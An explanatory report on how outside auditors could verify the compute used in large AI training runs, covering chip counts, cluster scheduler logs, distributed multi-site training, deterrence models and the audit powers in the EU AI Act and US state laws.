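# Auditing large AI training runs through chip supply chains, cluster records and inspection

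## What an audit of a training run has to establish

An audit of an AI training run is an outside check on what an operator has done with a large computing cluster. The operator is the company or state that runs the cluster, and the auditor may be a hired firm, a regulator or a foreign government. The technical literature calls the operator the prover and the auditor the verifier. Audits are needed because some laws and some proposed international agreements attach duties or limits to training runs above a given amount of computation, and outsiders cannot work out that amount from a company's products alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that testing public products would also miss every model the company keeps to itself.

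The idea comes from nuclear safeguards. The same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel and bomb material, so under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states declare about their nuclear activities. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted this approach to AI chips, with a design that combines chip logs, training records and tracking of the chip supply.

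### How a large training run works

For an auditor's purposes, an AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the code that applies them. Training sets the weights in steps. In each step, the software takes a batch of text or other data, measures how badly the model predicts it, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error (the gradient), and adjusts all the weights slightly. A large run repeats this step thousands or millions of times. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on interruptions in training, reports that such runs commonly use tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips for weeks to months.

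A large training run does not fit on a single chip. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights alone would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H100 chips. Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 of them. In one configuration, the eight chips in each server split the arithmetic of each layer, a group of sixteen servers held successive layers, and 128 such groups worked in parallel on different data. After every step, the groups exchanged gradients so that they all kept the same weights. For very long inputs, Meta also split each input among chips.

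Because the chips in a run depend on this exchange, in the usual set-up a single chip failure stops all of them. They then resume from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and everything else the run needs to continue. *FailBench* (2026), a comparison of recovery methods, cites more than 400 interruptions in 54 days for Llama 3. For about 100,000 chips spread over several buildings, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at one failure every 18 minutes. A full restart took ten of those minutes, which left 44% of the time for training. The paper's method restarts only the affected part of the cluster and raised that share to 80%. An auditor should therefore expect the genuine record of a large run to contain many restarts, and a log without any would be unusual.

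Checkpoints also matter to an auditor because they let someone else repeat part of the run later. But operators make them for their own convenience and need not keep them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends keeping the last three and deleting older ones automatically. An auditor who wants more checkpoints kept has to ask before the run starts.

Training usually begins with pre-training on a very large body of general data. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. Training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts are themselves outputs.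 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a set-up with separate clusters for generating attempts, scoring them and updating the weights, so an auditor who looked only at the generating cluster would see inference.

Auditors count in FLOP and in chip-hours. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the training compute of a run is the total number of them. A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves in useful arithmetic, connects the two:

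training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Meta's budget for the largest Llama 3 was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In the configuration described above, each chip delivered about 400 trillion FLOP per second, 41% of its peak. At that rate, the run needs about 26 million chip-hours, or 67 days on 16,384 chips without a break. An auditor can also calculate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the common approximation of six FLOP per active weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. With 405 billion weights, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. A full declaration of a run includes both the hardware figures and the model figures, and the totals calculated from each have to agree.

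They will agree only roughly, since utilisation varies widely. Llama 3 reached 38 to 43%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for steady pre-training on newer Nvidia chips, and 18% including the slow warm-up after restarts. An auditor who knows only the type of chip and the number of chip-hours is still uncertain about the compute by a factor of about two.

The rate at which each chip computes also varies with the stage of training. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a much smaller run, of about 250,000 chip-hours and 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Pre-training took about 235,000 of those chip-hours. The last stages, including fine-tuning, took 4,000, and each chip averaged about 25 trillion FLOP per second during them, compared with more than 60 trillion over the whole run.

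Published totals can also leave a lot out. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists chip-hours by stage for the released model, but excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. That is a fair way to describe a model, but it doesn't account for all the work done on a cluster.

### Amount, kind and purpose

Some people who call for audits of training runs may want to know how much compute a run used, others what kind of job it was, and others what the model was meant to do. The evidence is strongest for the amount of compute, weaker for the kind of job, and weakest for the model's intended purpose.

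The amount of compute is a physical quantity, and an auditor can estimate it with either of the two calculations above. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists this amount, and its division between training and inference, among the things outsiders can verify today or in the near future.

Workload classification means inferring the kind of job a cluster is running from outside signals such as power draw. It would answer some questions well enough, such as whether a cluster that supposedly serves customers has been training models. But Baker and colleagues think the split between training and inference is too coarse for most of the rules they consider. Developers use models to write training data for other models, which is inference done for the sake of training, and this may be a growing part of the work.

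The purpose of a training run is the hardest thing for an audit to establish. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so hardware measurements can't distinguish them. An auditor has to ask questions with measurable answers instead: whether the training text contains code for breaking into computers, what fraction of the steps were reinforcement learning, and how the model scores on an agreed test of dangerous skills. Shavit also suggests combining these measures into rules, such as one that bars a model trained to write code with more than a set number of FLOP from exceeding a set score on a set benchmark. Auditing does not settle whether such a rule catches the models people worry about.

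### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues set out what an auditor would have to show to conclude that no large run broke the rules. They started from the practice of the IAEA, which checks that a state's declarations are correct and complete, and arrived at four subgoals. The labels in brackets are theirs.

1. Declared jobs happened as described (1.A). Otherwise an operator could report a harmless run that never took place, to cover for a different one. The auditor reads the job and training records, compares them with measurements of power, network traffic and chip activity, and re-runs samples.
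2. Declared jobs obey the rule (1.B). An operator might report a forbidden run quite honestly and hope that nobody notices. Here the auditor needs a precise statement of the rule, fixed at the start of the audit, and then tests of the recorded data and code and of the finished model.
3. Known chips ran nothing else (2.A). The records may be accurate for every job they list and omit one. Compute accounting serves this subgoal: the auditor adds up the chip-hours, with physical measurements as a check, and sees whether enough remain unexplained for a prohibited run.
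4. No chips are hidden (2.B). All of the above is worth little if a second cluster stands somewhere else. The auditor counts chips from the factory onwards, follows them through resale, relocation and rental, inspects sites, and searches for clusters that nobody has declared.

If all four premises hold, the operator cannot have carried out a large rule-breaking run. But each premise is only as reliable as its evidence, and an operator that wants to cheat will target the one with the weakest checks. Suppose an auditor would catch a falsified record nine times in ten and a hidden cluster twice in ten. The operator will build the hidden cluster, and the auditor will have a 20% chance of detecting the violation, however good the record checks are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement mechanisms, likewise concludes that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they monitor only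 the compute that operators choose to show.

Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could split a forbidden run between unexplained hours on known chips and a small hidden cluster, keeping each part below the limit of detection. They suggest that the auditor might allow for this by looking for violations half the size of the one that matters.

Much of the technical work deals with one part of the list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes that the auditor record short codes, or hashes, of all data entering and leaving a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared jobs match the traffic. The paper explicitly leaves open whether those jobs were permitted and whether other clusters exist. Limiting the scope in this way is reasonable, as long as a good result on one subgoal isn't treated as proof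 that the operator has complied overall.

Some rules require less than the full set. A cap on how many chips an actor may own requires only the search for hidden chips, since what the chips run does not matter. A duty to run a particular job, such as serving customers the model they paid for, requires only proof that the job ran as described. An auditor checking a ban on some kind of training can skip the details of each inference job if reliable figures show how much compute went to training and how much to everything else.

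### Regulators, rivals and the covert adversary

How much proof is enough depends on who is auditing whom. A regulator can legally require a company in its own country to keep records, and a court can punish false ones. Rival states have no such powers over each other. The operator may be a government or have a government's help in hiding things, and Shavit wants a system to withstand state hackers and attacks on the hardware supply chain. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, rivals that don't trust each other would need hardware that detects tampering, and would have to examine its components jointly for back doors. Each side would also want to keep its weights and methods secret from the other. Intrusive checks between rivals do have some precedent. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for certainty that the United States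 was keeping to the same limits.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) turn this difference into four levels of assurance. At the limited and moderate levels, which they recommend for AI companies now or soon, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. Such an audit can find negligence and gaps between policy and practice, but not an undisclosed training run. High assurance would catch most large undisclosed runs, given adequate compute accounting. Very high or "treaty-grade" assurance is meant to hold even against a well-funded effort to cheat, as an agreement between the United States and China might require. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged neither of these two levels feasible yet. Of the four subgoals, the audits available today cover declared activity and provide almost no evidence on the rest.

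Any audit design also assumes something about how the operator will behave. Cryptographers have standard types for this, which *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) summarises. A semi-honest party follows the agreed procedure, while a malicious party may depart from it in any way. Aumann and Lindell thought that many real parties fit neither description, so in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* they defined a covert adversary, which may cheat in any way but does not want to be caught. Shavit assumes an operator of this type, which will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant.

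The assumption makes an audit much more practical. A covert operator hands over records on request because a refusal would look like guilt. Nuclear inspectors, similarly, may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. The auditor also does not have to catch every violation. Suppose that undetected cheating brings a gain G, that a caught operator loses the gain and incurs a penalty L, and that the chance of detection is p. Cheating is then worthwhile only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL. If the chance of detection is one half, any penalty larger than the gain deters cheating. If it is one in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain. An auditor can therefore check random samples, as long as they are large enough to make detection likely enough for the penalty to deter cheating.

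The assumption does not cover an operator that no longer minds discovery. A state might decide that a certain model is worth more to it than the treaty, or expect to finish training before anyone could respond. No detection rate would deter such a state, so an audit can only give warning, and the warning is useful only if the auditor reaches a finding before the run ends.

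## What the size of a cluster shows and what it leaves open

How long an auditor has before a run ends depends largely on how many chips it uses. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, does 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. That peak speed is close to the 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

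| Training compute | Time on the whole cluster | Share of a 90-day quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | 3% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 32% |
| 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 90 days | 100% |

An inspector could leave such a site on a Monday morning, and by Thursday the operator could have finished a run of 10^25 FLOP.

### The upper limit

The number of chips puts an upper limit on how much computation the operator can have done, but it doesn't show how the operator used the chips within that limit. This cluster of 100,000 chips could not have trained a model with 10^28 FLOP in one quarter. In that time, it could have done one training run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty runs of 10^25 FLOP, or only inference, and an inspector would count the same 100,000 chips in each case.

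The 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the table is realistic for a well-run job, but a strict upper limit has to be higher. At 100% utilisation, the cluster would do 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in the quarter. No real job reaches 100%, but an auditor who wants a safe limit should assume higher utilisation than the operator is likely to reach. At 60%, for example, the limit is 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

Peak speed also depends on how many bits the software uses for each number. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes informal training benchmarks on a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s. Each chip delivered between 711 and 815 trillion FLOP per second, roughly twice the rate that Meta reported for Llama 3. The paper calculates utilisation from a peak of 1,979 trillion, the chip's rate for 8-bit numbers, so its figure of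 36 to 41% is about the same as Meta's. An auditor who assumed 16-bit arithmetic would have put the limit for such a job at half the correct value. The operator should therefore declare the number format along with the type of chip.

Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training and considerably less for reinforcement learning, which is much slower because the chips spend a lot of their time on inference. At 10% utilisation, the 100,000 chips would need 116 days for 10^26 FLOP.

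The chip count also has to cover the whole period, because fleets grow quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used chips equivalent to 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. An auditor who applied the end-of-2025 figure to the whole year would overstate what OpenAI could have computed in 2025 by 60% or more.

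### How companies divide their fleets

Developers rarely publish how they use their chips, so most of the evidence comes from their spending. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for inference. It separately estimated that the final training runs of the released models cost about $0.5 billion. On these figures, final runs took about 7% of the compute spending and inference about a quarter. The remaining two thirds went on other research and development, which Denain and Wu say includes experiments at various scales, the production of synthetic training data, and models that the company never releases.

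The estimate is rough. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter are projections. OpenAI spread its research spending over "multiple years", which Epoch took to mean two. The total also leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive of the runs, Epoch had better evidence on the cluster, partly from satellite pictures, than on the training compute. It could still only estimate that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and that the run took 90 to 165 days, which gives a range of 86 million to 396 million chip-hours.

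Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu put the share of final runs in research spending at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model and related models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Still, all three companies used most of their research compute on something other than the models they released, despite being very different in size and based in two countries.

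Denain and Wu warn that they measured spending, not FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently, with more waiting and more failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. This is less of a drawback for an auditor, who has to explain chip-hours, because companies that rent chips pay by the chip-hour. An operator that accounts only for its released models leaves out most of its chip-hours.

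A bigger fleet doesn't necessarily mean a bigger run, either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its yearly research spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. The explanation is that OpenAI had found better uses for compute after pre-training, above all reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. For example, a developer that spends $2 million on this stage might need only $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million. The exact ratio is uncertain and varies with the benchmark, but if it is roughly right, limiting training compute is a poor way to limit what a model can do. An auditor who inferred the size of the next run from the growth of the fleet would have predicted an increase in compute, when it very likely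 fell.

The split between research and inference varies too much to serve as a rule of thumb. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly equally between the two in 2025, after using more for research the year before. Anthropic shifted the other way. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion that the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 44% a year earlier. The rest includes Anthropic's own use of its models, which is also inference. The filing doesn't disclose how Anthropic divides its compute. It describes the compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the same chip may serve customers in the afternoon and train a model at night.

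The owner's name is also a poor guide to who uses a cluster and for what. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By Google's account, about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the other half with internal services such as content recommendation. Meta's chips were divided about equally between recommender systems and advanced AI in mid-2025. A site's user can also change without any chips being moved. In 2026, xAI rented all of its Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic. That site could do 10^25 FLOP in about a day. According to a stock-market filing by xAI's parent company, SpaceX, quoted in Willison (2026), xAI was training its Grok 5 model at the neighbouring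 Colossus II while Anthropic also rented capacity there. Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

Secrecy makes this harder between rival states. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The operator of such a cluster has legitimate reasons not to say what each chip was doing, and an operator who was cheating could give the same reasons.

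### What logs of real clusters add

Spending figures cover whole companies over months. Far more detail is available in the logs of a cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, and a few operators have published statistics from these logs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 on Seren and Kalos, two clusters of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Konishi and colleagues studied the SAKURAONE cluster, which a single project used exclusively from December 2024 to March 2025 to build Japanese medical models.

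| Cluster | Jobs | Share of all jobs | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos (2,416 A100s) | Pre-training | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Kalos | Evaluation of models | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Seren (2,288 A100s) | Pre-training | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| SAKURAONE (800 H100s) | On 17 or more servers | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| SAKURAONE | On a single server | 76.9% | 1.8% |

A small number of large jobs used most of the chip time on all three clusters. An auditor who checked every job on Kalos except pre-training would have covered about 97% of the jobs but only 6% of the chip time. An operator's statement that it has documented nearly all its jobs is therefore of very little use until the auditor weights the jobs by chip-hours.

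Seren and Kalos also show that clusters of similar size can be used differently. They had the same owner and type of chip and differed in size by about 5%, but pre-training took 94% of the chip time on one and less than 70% on the other.

These figures are compatible with the spending data, in which final runs take a small share. The logs cover every pre-training job, including experiments and failed runs, whereas Epoch and Denain and Wu counted only the last run behind each released model. The logs also exclude inference for customers, because the Shanghai laboratory served its models from a separate cluster. They cover hundreds or thousands of chips, not hundreds of thousands. An auditor can reasonably expect large jobs to dominate other development clusters, but shouldn't assume the same percentages for a shared commercial fleet.

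Konishi and colleagues report that from mid-January to early March 2025, the project regularly started jobs on 17 to 32 servers to continue training existing 70-billion-weight models. From mid-February, jobs on 3 to 16 servers became more common as the work moved on to fine-tuning. An inspector's findings from January would therefore have poorly described how the cluster was used in March, even though the hardware had not changed.

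Cancelled jobs took 73.5% of the chip time because people training models set a generous maximum number of steps, watch the results, and stop the job when it has converged or is making no progress. An auditor who dismissed cancelled jobs as false starts would have missed most of the training. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of jobs but only 0.3% of the chip time, because most of them failed early.

The designers of SAKURAONE also asked for far more computing capacity than one training run needs, because they expected repeated and overlapping runs. Their main job was to continue the pre-training of a 70-billion-weight model on about 300 billion tokens within four months. At six FLOP per weight per token, that takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4% of what 800 such chips can do in four months at 40% of their 16-bit peak. An auditor who found that the declared model accounted for a few per cent of a cluster's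 capacity could not judge from that alone whether anything was wrong.

The Shanghai figures depend on sorting jobs into types by the department that submitted them and by details such as the job's name. This works when nobody has a reason to choose a misleading name, but an auditor would have to take seriously the possibility that someone does.

### Runs that span several sites

An auditor can also be wrong to dismiss a site because it is too small to carry out a large run alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Twenty such sites would have the 100,000 chips of the example above, and could do 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter if the connections between them caused no delay. Each site would contribute about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so an auditor who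 checked one site at a time for runs of 10^26 FLOP would pass all twenty.

Whether the connections between sites slow training depends on what data they have to carry. In a set-up like Meta's for Llama 3, the chips running one copy of the model exchange results many times in every step, but the copies exchange only gradients, once per step. An operator with several sites would therefore keep each copy within one site and send only the gradients between sites.

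A site of 5,000 chips has enough memory to train a model with 2 trillion weights. During training, each weight commonly takes up sixteen bytes: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient, and twelve for values the software stores to adjust it. The model therefore needs 32 terabytes, the memory of 400 chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus some working space. A site with 5,000 of these chips has room for about ten copies.

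Measurements by Konishi and colleagues suggest that exchanging gradients makes up the smaller part of the traffic. They profiled a benchmark with a 175-billion-weight model on 256 chips. Communication took 16% of each step, and most of it overlapped with computation. Passing results between successive groups of layers took 91% of the communication time, and combining gradients between copies of the model took about 4%. These figures come from one type of chip on a very fast local network, and gradients would take a much larger share over a slow link.

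The gradients of 2 trillion weights, at two bytes each, come to 4 terabytes. Each site can first add up the gradients from its own copies of the model, so it has to send and receive 4 terabytes per step. If a step takes ten seconds, a link that keeps pace has to carry 3,200 gigabits per second in each direction. That is a lot for a long-distance connection but ordinary inside a data centre, where each SAKURAONE server, for example, has eight 400-gigabit ports for exchanging data with other servers. The distance itself adds little delay, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about five milliseconds.

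Now suppose the operator can get only 400 gigabits per second. Each exchange then takes 80 seconds. If the sites exchange gradients after every ten-second step and wait for the result, the chips compute only 11% of the time. But the sites can instead train separately for several steps and then average their weights, which takes about as much traffic as one exchange of gradients. Averaging every ten steps keeps the chips computing 56% of the time, and averaging every hundred steps raises that to 93%. Software that computes during the transfer would raise these shares further.

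This calculation leaves out the effect on the model. Between exchanges, the copies learn from different data and drift apart, so their average may be worse than a model whose copies stayed synchronized. The operator may need extra computation to make up the difference, and the cost of a multi-site run depends on how much it needs. A company that isn't hiding a run would usually build one large site instead, although operators do spread jobs over several buildings, as in the 100,000-chip set-up that Salpekar and colleagues describe.

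Scher and Thiergart expect most large runs to take place in a few large data centres if there are no restrictions, but they expect a ban to push violators towards highly distributed training. If they are right, where developers train models today is weak evidence of where a forbidden run would take place. A state that wanted a model badly enough might accept a distributed run that took twice as many chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart therefore think auditors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres when the suspected violator is a state with ample resources. Partly for this reason, they would rather track chips than rely on finding secret buildings.

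Reinforcement learning lowers the minimum size further. The chips that generate a model's attempts at a task hold only the weights. For the same 2-trillion-weight model, the weights take up 4 terabytes, which is the memory of 50 chips. A site with only these chips receives new weights from time to time and sends back text, so an inspector there would see only inference. Updating the weights once an hour needs a connection of about 9 gigabits per second, and sending the text needs far less.

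Scher and Thiergart propose physically hindering distributed training by connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text, so a group could still serve users, but gradients would take too long to send. Given the figures above, the limit would probably have to be strict. A limit that only made it impractical to exchange data after every step could still allow an exchange every hundred steps or hourly weight updates.

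The sites may belong to different operators or lie in different countries. The article in War on the Rocks calls a run spread over several firms or jurisdictions "an accounting and attribution problem". Each firm's records might be accurate and still show a job below the threshold. To find the violation, an auditor would have to add up all the firms' records and establish that the jobs produced one model.

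### What a chip count can settle

Where a legal duty depends on the size of the cluster itself, a reliable count is all the auditor needs. For rules about training runs, a count can show that a site is too small to have carried out a given run by itself. The smallest sufficient number of chips is

chips = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds available)

With the same chips at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days or 7,900 for a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 chips for 90 days or 790 for a year, so an operator willing to wait a year could complete one on a cluster the size of SAKURAONE. Before ruling out a site, an auditor has to decide the longest run it considers plausible, and a secret project may be willing to wait longer than a company with competitors.

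A training run can be distributed across several sites, so the auditor also has to limit the total number of chips at all the sites it exempts. One site with 400 chips is too small to be a concern under a limit of 10^26 FLOP. A hundred such sites have 40,000 chips and could reach that limit in 72 days, if the links between the sites were good enough. A workable exemption would therefore cap both the number of chips at each site and the total across all exempt sites belonging to one operator or country.

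It also makes sense to inspect the largest sites first, since a day at a large site covers more chip-hours than a day at a small one. Size is a better guide than the developer's fame. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, so an audit confined to them would leave out most of the hardware. Some visits should still go to small sites chosen at random, because an operator that wants to cheat will prefer the sites nobody visits.

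Finally, a count of all the chips gives the total that the operator has to account for. The bigger the fleet, the larger the share the operator must account for to rule out a hidden run of a given size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken 31% of that fleet's capacity in a quarter, so accounting for 70% of the chip-hours would have ruled one out. By the end of 2025, the same run would have taken less than 2% of the fleet's quarterly capacity, and ruling it out would have required accounting for more than 98% of the chip-hours.

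## Fixing the claim and the authority to ask for records

Most of the evidence that an auditor needs to account for a fleet's chip-hours belongs to the operator. Before asking for it, the auditor has to write down the claim that the records should confirm or refute. A usable claim would be that between 1 January and 31 March, no job or chain of jobs on the operator's chips used more than 10^25 FLOP to train the weights of one model. This specifies a period, a set of chips and a quantity, and it covers chains of jobs so that the operator can't present one long run as several short ones. A claim such as "The company trains its models responsibly" is too vague to audit because no record could contradict it.

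A law, contract or treaty must also give the auditor the right to see the records. An auditor who may read only what the company writes about itself can test far fewer claims than one who may read the cluster's job records.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

An operator may claim that a run stayed below a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a limit applies. To check this, the auditor needs both the hardware figures and the model figures for the run. The closer the run came to the threshold, the more exact these figures have to be. If the estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, a run declared at 3 × 10^24 FLOP is still below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but one declared at 8 × 10^24 could be above it. The auditor also has to know where the starting weights came from. Two runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP are each below the threshold, but if the second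 continued from the weights of the first, the resulting model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above it.

To show that a reported run is complete and accurate, the operator has to supply more detail about fewer jobs. The auditor asks for a training transcript (the stored data order, settings and intermediate weights) and re-runs some segments of it. Each segment must begin with the weights at which the previous one ended, from the random starting values to the finished model. If they all do, the operator had little opportunity to add extra training steps, although it may have used a lot of undeclared compute to generate the training data. The auditor can do this without looking at any other job on the cluster.

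The claim that a cluster did only inference covers every job at the site, so a single training job would make it false. The auditor needs the full list of jobs, and measurements of power and network traffic to check that the chips behaved accordingly. These checks are imperfect, so the claim should include an allowance. On the 100,000-chip cluster, 1% of three months' capacity is 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is about 3% of a 10^26 FLOP training run but almost a third of a 10^25 FLOP run. The parties also have to agree on whether "inference" includes generating attempts for reinforcement learning. If it doesn't, the auditor has to find out where the outputs went, for example by matching them with customers' requests and bills.

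Hardware records are little help when an operator claims that a run excluded certain data or methods. The auditor needs the data and the code, plus re-runs showing that they produced the model in question. Reading a random sample of the data can easily miss rare violations. Suppose a training set has 15.6 trillion tokens, as Llama 3's budget implied, in documents of 1,000 tokens, and 10,000 of those documents break the rule. An auditor who reads a million documents at random has a 47% chance of finding at least one violation. A program can search the whole set, but it finds only text that resembles its search terms. The absence of a method such as reinforcement learning is easier to check, because that method needs its own kind of job.

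### European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving an outside body the right to check a training run. It applies to providers, the companies that put a model on the market. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and the provider takes on extra duties such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The largest Llama 3 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The second condition matters for clusters that can finish such a run in days, because a notice sent two weeks after the crossing could arrive long after the run ended.

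According to the Act's preamble, "cumulative" compute includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, so an auditor checking the European figure has to count the inference used to produce that data.

Annex XI of the Act, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to document the training compute, the training time and the model's energy consumption. These figures and the number of chips constrain one another. A provider that understated its FLOP would also have to understate the time and energy, or explain an oddly low utilisation. But a provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources, in which case the energy figure isn't a separate check.

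The Commission has been able to demand this documentation since 2 August 2026, the start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. It may also request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider faces a fine if it fails to respond or if it gives incomplete or misleading information.

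According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office may also evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if the office wants to investigate systemic risks. For such an evaluation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record how the Commission used the model.

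None of these provisions mentions the job logs or power readings of the cluster that trained the model. The hosting infrastructure, where the finished model runs, may be at a different site. The Commission could argue that it needs the job logs to check a declared figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, since the extra duties depend on that figure, and some of the provider's employees can presumably read those logs. This argument is reasonable for the records of one declared model but much weaker for a list of everything the cluster did. The Act also gives the Commission little power over a model that a company trains and never puts on the market. European law therefore covers company documents and arguably the cluster records behind a declared model, but it hardly covers an undeclared run.

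The procedure is also slow compared with a training run. Before fining a provider, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. In 21 days, the 100,000-chip cluster could do another 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, but the regulation's only example is keeping a model off the market, which wouldn't interrupt training.

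### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so Llama 3 falls well short. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. The company writes all of these documents about itself. The law gives the state no right to read a cluster's job records, and it doesn't list training compute among the items required in each model's report. SB 53 does protect certain employees who report dangers, which may be more useful against an undeclared run than any of the documents.

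New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53. According to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, the final version sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million, but replaces the original bill's safety duties with transparency requirements. Like SB 53, it covers only company documents.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits starting in 2028, so auditors cannot yet use it to see cluster records or company documents. The records they will need then depend on the claim they are testing. An auditor can rely on policies, test results and interviews to confirm that a developer followed its own safety framework, and has little reason to open the scheduler's logs for that. The auditor would need those logs to confirm that the developer has declared every model the law covers.

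The state penalties are too small to deter a well-funded developer from hiding a run. Suppose the developer gains $100 million by hiding it and loses that gain if caught. With an additional penalty of $3 million, hiding the run is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above 97%. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, and a chance of detection above 14% would be enough to deter it.

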